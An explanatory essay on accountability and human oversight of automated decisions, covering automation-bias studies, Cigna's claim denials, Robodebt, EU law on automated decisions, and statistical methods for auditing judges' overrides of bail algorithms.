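If a machine loses someone's savings or sends the wrong person to jail, the victim will want someone to be accountable. Being accountable can mean giving reasons for the decision, hearing an appeal, compensating the people harmed, or taking the blame. Many people want a human involved in high-stakes decisions for this reason, but an institution can often provide accountability after the decision has been made.

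| | Who can do it afterwards | When it needs a person at the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The organisation, from its records | If the reasons depend on something only that person saw |
| Hearing appeals | A reviewer with the power to change the result | If nobody can undo the harm |
| Paying compensation | The organisation or its insurer | Never |
| Taking the blame | Whoever chose, built or managed the machine | If the blame is for failing to step in |

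If a bank's software wrongly refuses a woman a mortgage, the bank can tell her which facts counted against her, as long as the software kept a record. An employee who had no part in the refusal can reopen the case, the bank can refund what she paid for the survey, and a regulator can punish the manager who ignored earlier complaints. None of this requires a person to approve each refusal.

An appeal is less useful to a defendant who has already spent three months in jail, so someone should hear the defendant's side before the decision. People may also have a right to a particular person's judgement, as the parties to an arbitration do.

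### Whether accountability makes people more careful

A person who expects to answer for a decision might check the machine more carefully, and people's checking could improve a lot. In the flight experiment described earlier, 23% of the students with a computer aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, as Skitka reported to NASA.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar flight task and made students accountable for different things. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for their speed or for keeping the aircraft on target did not improve in this way. By the same logic, a hospital that judges radiologists on scans per hour shouldn't expect them to catch more of a program's mistakes. According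 to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), skill in using AI, unlike accountability for accuracy, doesn't reliably reduce automation bias.

Other experiments give mixed results:

- *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students made more mistakes when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.
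- Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.
- In a hiring study that BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes, reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility didn't help.

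The threat of losing money can make decisions worse. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose pay spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they became less accurate and worse at telling when to follow it.

An employer also has to choose whether to judge people by their methods or by their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, examines this choice. Results are a poor guide when errors are rare. If a machine errs once in a thousand cases, someone who approves 500 outputs without looking at them has a 61% chance of approving no errors. The employer would learn more by checking whether the person opened the files, though staff can learn to open files without reading them.

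### How blame affects bail decisions

A judge who releases a defendant before trial takes a visible risk, because the newspapers may blame the judge if the defendant commits a crime. But when a judge jails a defendant, nobody can prove that the defendant would have behaved well if released.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law that gave judges a recommendation and, with it, some protection from blame. Court staff already used a checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. The law, introduced in June 2011, left the checklist unchanged but recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases.

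The study covers about 131,000 cases and compares defendants who got the new recommendation with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional, and this may have caused some of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20% or so, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

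Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. The judges could see that these defendants were low-risk, so they learned nothing new from the rating.

In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × cost of blame for releasing > chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost of blame for jailing.

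Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge would lose 10 units from the blame for a bad release. The expected loss from releasing the defendant is 2 units. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and the judge would lose 3 units if that happened, for an expected loss of 1.5 units. The judge therefore sets money bail. If the recommendation shifts 40% of the blame for a bad release to the legislature, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2 units, and the judge releases the defendant even though the defendant is no less dangerous than before.

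Albright calls the results "consistent with" this explanation, but they do not establish it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Public scrutiny can instead push judges to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rates at which defendants missed court or committed new crimes changed little. The extra scrutiny therefore seems to have put more people in jail without making the public noticeably safer.

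Both studies suggest that judges respond to the risk of blame as well as to the risk the defendant poses. A sound recommendation can correct for this, for example when lawmakers want to stop judges from jailing people mainly to protect themselves from blame. But an unsound recommendation would protect judges who follow it just as well.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators can protect an automated system the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, and the system keeps its good reputation.

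One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

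Much of the American coverage of Air France flight 447 also focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes on this type of plane and had begun replacing them, but the ones on this plane hadn't been replaced yet. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Pilots on the 737 MAX had even less control over what happened to them, since Boeing hadn't told them about MCAS.

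In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

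The Uber driver and the company can both be blamed. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the journey, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against this. People are bad at monitoring reliable machines, as Mackworth showed in 1948, so a company makes a poor decision when it relies on one person to stay alert for hours.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display wrongly showed that it had not delivered a dose, so operators could not have known about the fault. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are more likely to become scapegoats after a dramatic accident, when journalists need an explanation before investigators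 have one.

### Denying 300,000 insurance claims

Some organisations use a person's signature without giving that person time to make a decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes an example. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments it would pay for. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a large batch and without opening the patient's file.

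Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Their oversight was nominal, because nobody can read a medical record in that time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx checked billing codes for common, inexpensive procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the checks took place after treatment. This is a reasonable defence of automating simple claims, but it doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures added. A patient whose claim is denied after treatment may also have to pay the bill. Patients could appeal, but for one type of test, Cigna had expected only about 5% to do so.

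Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

### Robodebt

Australia's government removed most of the human checking from its search for welfare overpayments under the Robodebt scheme. Payments depended on a person's income in each two-week period, but the scheme divided their annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every period.

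Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits. Their income averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so it looks as if they hid that amount every fortnight while they were unemployed. Before Robodebt, an official would usually have investigated the difference, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

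Between 2015 and 2019 the government used this method to claim about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. It had no legal basis for doing so. A 2021 court settlement cancelled the debts, refunded what people had paid and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The official inquiry, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that several people had known about the problem. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging income in this way might be unlawful, but ministers approved a proposal that said no change in the law was necessary. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department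 responsible for the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In 2018 outside lawyers gave the government draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never asked them to finish it.

Appeals worked for some individuals but didn't stop the scheme. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government accepted these rulings in the individual cases but went on using the method for everyone else. It didn't appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts.

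An official who checked each case would probably have caught many of the false debts, because one set of payslips could show that the average was wrong. But more checking wouldn't have fixed the failure of the people at the top, who had the information and power to stop the scheme. An appeals system needs a way to change the rule when the same mistake keeps coming up.

### EU law in December 2026

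Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

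A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the machine's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. The agency wouldn't tell her how it weighed the facts, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, the agency that calculated her score, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked. The court didn't specify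 how heavily a lender must rely on a score for its calculation to count as a decision.

A Dutch case shows what counts as real human involvement. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not proved meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

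These protections may become weaker. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to a study reported by Turki, this change would have strengthened Uber's position. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so Article 22 still applies unchanged.

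The second law is the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

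These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The new dates appear in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Whether to keep oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which people can't do reliably. These rules then give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm because a person will supervise it, and can blame that person when it fails.

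Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned human oversight works in tests. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

An experiment by the European Commission's own research centre supports part of Green's argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes how 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

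People who review an AI's recommendations one at a time can probably do little to detect discrimination. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of men for a loan and 50% of equally qualified women. Each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. An organisation that wants to prevent discrimination should therefore test the AI's recommendations as a group, which doesn't require anyone to review each case.

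But the experiment is a poor reason to abolish human oversight, because overseers have other uses. A person can notice that the software has confused two applicants with the same name, or listen to a driver who says a faulty phone caused the supposed fraud. The Uber drivers also won partly because the law required meaningful human intervention and the company had to prove it had taken place. Without such a rule, Uber could have said its software made the decision.

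The rules would work better if regulators asked for evidence that human reviewers catch mistakes. A company could report how long its reviewers spend on each case, how often they change the result, and how many planted errors they find. If the reviewers find hardly any of the planted errors, the company shouldn't be able to use their signatures as proof that a person made the decision.

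## Checking whether overrides help, with evidence from bail

An organisation that lets people override a machine should check whether the overrides improve its decisions. This is fairly easy in a laboratory, because researchers know the right answer for every case. At work, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another offence before trial only if the judge releases the defendant instead of keeping them in jail.

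This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the cases that the decision-maker selected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the software would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right, but when the officer refused someone the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

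An auditor can't fill this gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because a judge may have a good reason for jailing someone that the data doesn't record. For example, two defendants could have identical records even though one of them shouted threats at a witness in the corridor.

### Learning from judges who disagree

Courts often assign cases to judges by a rota, so chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets, and each judge's defendants should be about equally risky. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 800. An auditor can take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are on record, and remove the 100 with the highest risk scores. If 120 of the remaining 800 committed misconduct, compared with 140 of the strict judge's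 800, then using the score to choose the extra 100 people to jail would have worked better than the strict judge's decisions.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to compare New York City judges with a machine-learning model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the results. In simulations, using the model could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. When stricter judges jailed more people, they drew them from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones.

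These gains are estimates of what the model could have done, and they rely on assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. A later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, which made weaker assumptions about what judges want, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Using a model's decisions in the cases where those judges made such mistakes improved the results. Replacing every judge's decisions could make the results better or worse, depending on how one weighed the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct.

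### Comparing at the same release rate

Kleinberg's team compared judges with a model they had never seen. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm used facts such as age, earlier arrests and current charges. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

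A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people in general, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her accuracy. A strict judge could have a low misconduct rate just by releasing very few people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number.

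Suppose a judge releases 1,000 of 1,250 defendants, and an algorithm is used to select the same number by lowest risk score. The two groups have 900 people in common, and each includes 100 people who aren't in the other.

| | Misconduct under the judge | Misconduct under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 900 people both would release | 130 | 130 |
| 100 people only one would release | 50 | 26 |
| All 1,000 released | 180 (18%) | 156 (15.6%) |

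The judge's choices lead to 24 more cases of misconduct, an increase of 2.4 percentage points, with the same number of people in jail. But nobody can count the 26 cases in the table, because the judge jailed those 100 people.

Angelova and colleagues estimated such missing figures from differences between judges. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant in the group were released. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so they didn't have to extend the line far.

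On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.4). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure is much less certain (interval roughly 40% to 97%).

Even experienced judges can do worse than chance when deciding whom to release. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9% among the people they jailed. That estimate is rough, and the true rate among jailed defendants could be higher than the rate among those released. Releasing everyone would also have increased total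 misconduct from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, which was the only clear difference in background. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences in performance weren't only luck.

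Both groups also treated the algorithm's inputs similarly, but they differed in how they used contextual information. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug or alcohol problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones put more on demographic facts, especially race. Court records showed that the worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though those defendants posed a higher risk.

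The worse judges also overreacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while already on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the extra jailing did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate, and it mainly affected non-white defendants.

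The better judges' advantage may come only partly from better prediction. These judges set money bail less often and more often required drug treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim. If treatment keeps someone out of trouble, the judge has lowered the risk as well as estimated it. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention can't lower risk this way, though a court could attach the same conditions to its recommendations.

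### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge whose overrides lead to more misconduct by defendants than the algorithm's recommendations would have may be pursuing a different goal. She might care more about violence than missed hearings, or accept some extra risk to treat racial groups more equally. Her overrides could then be sensible despite the higher misconduct rate.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. They also repeated the analysis counting only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and the results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate also tended to be fairer to non-white defendants, so concern for racial equality doesn't explain the poor results. When the researchers split the cases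 by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group.

This deals with the most obvious alternative aims, but not all of them. A judge who quietly favours parents of young children could still look like a bad forecaster. She would be breaking this city's rules, but some people might think she was right to. The method is also much less suitable for sentencing, where the law allows judges to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. An organisation therefore has to decide what its decisions are meant to achieve before it can audit them.

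### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers can also handle missing outcomes by choosing at random which cases come with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, calls it the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in criminal justice. A judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation.

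A judge can mistakenly release someone who then commits misconduct, or require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second mistake cannot be observed directly, but a trial can still show whether it becomes more or less common when judges see the score, for example by comparing 1,000 cases decided without the score to 1,000 decided with it.

| | Without the score | With the score |
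|---|---|---|
| Released, then misconduct | 150 | 155 |
| Released, no misconduct | 550 | 565 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because chance divided the cases, both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With the score, judges released 15 more of these people, so they must have required needless bail from 15 fewer. They also released five more people who committed misconduct. In general,

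change in mistakes = change in releases with misconduct − change in releases without misconduct,

which here is 5 − 15 = −10. The judges made ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many of the people on cash bail needed it.

In the real trial, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judges' error rate and changed few of their decisions. Judges decided as recommended in 75.5% of cases when they saw the recommendation and 69.9% when they didn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions in American courts generally.

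The trial never let the score decide alone, but the researchers could work out what it would have recommended in every case. Outcomes are missing for people whom the judge put on cash bail but the score would have released, about 9% of the cases decided without the score. A range for the score's performance comes from assuming first that all of these people would have behaved well, and then that none would. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by using both halves of the trial. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the score, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

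The two studies made different comparisons, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. The Wisconsin score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges required it for about 25%. The score may have ranked defendants well but had too strict a cutoff. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by comparing judges with an algorithm at equal release rates. The Wisconsin analysis was also interim, and it covered about 40% of the trial's cases and one score in one county.

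### Overrides in other settings

Staff at the child-welfare hotline described earlier were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer had displayed it wrongly. An auditor can use a fault like that as a natural test, by calculating the correct scores afterwards and checking whether staff departed more often from the scores that were wrong. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites other research suggesting that caseworkers' overrides may improve accuracy and reduce racial gaps.

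Angelova and colleagues report that Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in 2018 that managers who overrode a hiring algorithm more often ended up with worse hires overall. This suggests that the typical override did harm, but it doesn't rule out a minority of managers with good judgement, like the 10% of judges.

Overrides in New York City have been racially unequal. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which estimates whether a defendant will return to court, recommended release without bail or supervision at similar rates for Black (87%), Hispanic (88%) and white (85%) defendants. The table shows what judges did in violent felony cases when the tool recommended release.

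| | Released without conditions | Given bail or held in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic defendants | 32% | 39% |
| White defendants | 43% | 29% |

The 17-point gap between Black and white defendants fell to 9 points after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including criminal history and housing. Judges gave these facts extra weight although the tool had already taken them into account. This double-counting widened the racial gap even where judges weren't thinking about race. Some of the remaining 9 points may reflect racial bias or facts missing from the data.

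The report doesn't prove that the overrides were mistakes. Of the people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every hearing, but because of the selective labels problem, we can't infer much from this about the people judges held. The researchers also couldn't tell whether judges had considered the tool's recommendation. If a judge never looked at it, the disagreement is still informative, but it isn't an override in the usual sense.

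### Setting up an audit

An organisation can use the same methods to audit its own overrides.

1. Log every case, including those in which the person followed the machine. Record the machine's inputs and recommendation, the person's decision and the reason for any override, all before the outcome is known.
2. Assign cases at random, or by a rota, among people who do the same job.
3. Find or estimate the missing outcomes, then compare each person with the machine at the same rate of release, approval or referral.
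4. Estimate each person's record, with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.
5. Widen, narrow or remove discretion according to the results, and repeat the audit.

The log has to include the inputs because people can override a machine by changing what they enter. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in the American pretrial system. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who formally overrides the recommendation has to give the court a written reason. But officers also influence the score through how they fill in the form, for instance by deciding whether casual work counts as a job. An officer who thinks the score is unfair can change an answer, and the log will show no override. To catch this, an auditor can ask a second officer to fill in a sample of the forms independently.

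The reasons judges give for overrides won't always be the real ones. Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that judges respond to the risk of blame, and few would write that down. The stated reasons are still useful, because an auditor can check whether overrides that cite a particular fact tend to turn out well.

Where random assignment is impossible, an organisation can sometimes obtain the missing outcomes in another way. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its officers want to refuse, and accept the losses in order to learn whether such applicants repay. A court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants a judge considers dangerous, so it has to rely on differences between judges or on a trial like the one in Wisconsin.

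Comparing at equal rates matters even when outcomes are available. Most high-risk defendants commit no misconduct, so a judge who released all of them would be right most of the time, even with no skill at predicting which ones would commit it.

### Why a few dozen overrides aren't enough

Overrides are easier to check in road maintenance than in bail. If an engineer overrides a model's forecast of whether the roads will freeze overnight, everyone knows the next morning whether the engineer was right. Suppose the engineer overrides the model 40 times and is right 24 times, or 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so the engineer could be good at overriding the model or slightly worse than a coin toss.

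Luck is an even bigger problem when an organisation tries to identify the people who override best. If 60 engineers each made 40 overrides by tossing a coin, about eight would be right at least 60% of the time. A manager who gave those eight more freedom to override would be rewarding luck. The manager would need nearly 800 overrides from one engineer to have an 80% chance of detecting that the engineer is right 55% of the time rather than 50%.

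One partial solution is to combine each person's record with the average for the group. The weight on the person's own record should be

v / (v + 0.25/n),

where n is the number of overrides, v is the variance in people's true success rates, and 0.25/n is roughly the variance that luck adds. Suppose engineers are right 48% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so v is 0.0025. An engineer who was right in 60% of 40 overrides gets a weight of 0.29 and an estimated true rate of about 51%. With the same success rate over 400 overrides, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is about 58%.

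Bail is harder because many outcomes are missing. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides each, and more than half of those overrides were decisions to jail someone. The researchers considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. They estimated that about 10% of judges beat the algorithm but couldn't reliably identify which ones. Even for the judge in the earlier example, with 180 cases of misconduct among 1,000 released defendants, the interval for the misconduct rate is 15.6% to 20.4%. The algorithm's estimated rate of 15.6% is at the edge of that interval and is also uncertain.

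### Changing how much discretion people have

An organisation can find out which reasons for overriding are reliable sooner than it can find out which people are. If the 60 engineers log 2,400 overrides and 400 cite standing water on the road, those 400 are enough for a useful estimate. If the engineers were right in 57% of them, the interval is about 52% to 62%, and the organisation should keep allowing overrides for that reason. If they were right in only 43%, it should stop allowing them. A court could use the same approach to discourage judges from jailing people for having an out-of-state address. When a reason proves reliable, the organisation can also add the relevant fact to the machine's inputs, so that everyone benefits from what the best people noticed.

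Individual discretion should change more slowly. People whose whole interval shows them doing better than the machine could override it freely. People whose interval includes zero difference, as most will at first, could override it only for approved reasons or with a colleague's agreement. People whose whole interval shows them doing worse should stop overriding it, at least until they have had training and feedback.

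Courts have fewer options, since the law usually requires a judge to make the decision. Goh and colleagues recommend training New York's judges and regularly telling them how well the tool predicts. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges more about the people they released who went on to commit misconduct. Judges would also need to hear about the many who committed none, or the feedback could make them overreact as the worse judges already did.

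People who lose the power to override can still record what they would have done in a random sample of cases. This shows whether their judgement has improved, and it may give an early warning if the machine gets worse. The organisation should repeat the audit whenever it changes the machine, because the break-even point for overrides changes too.
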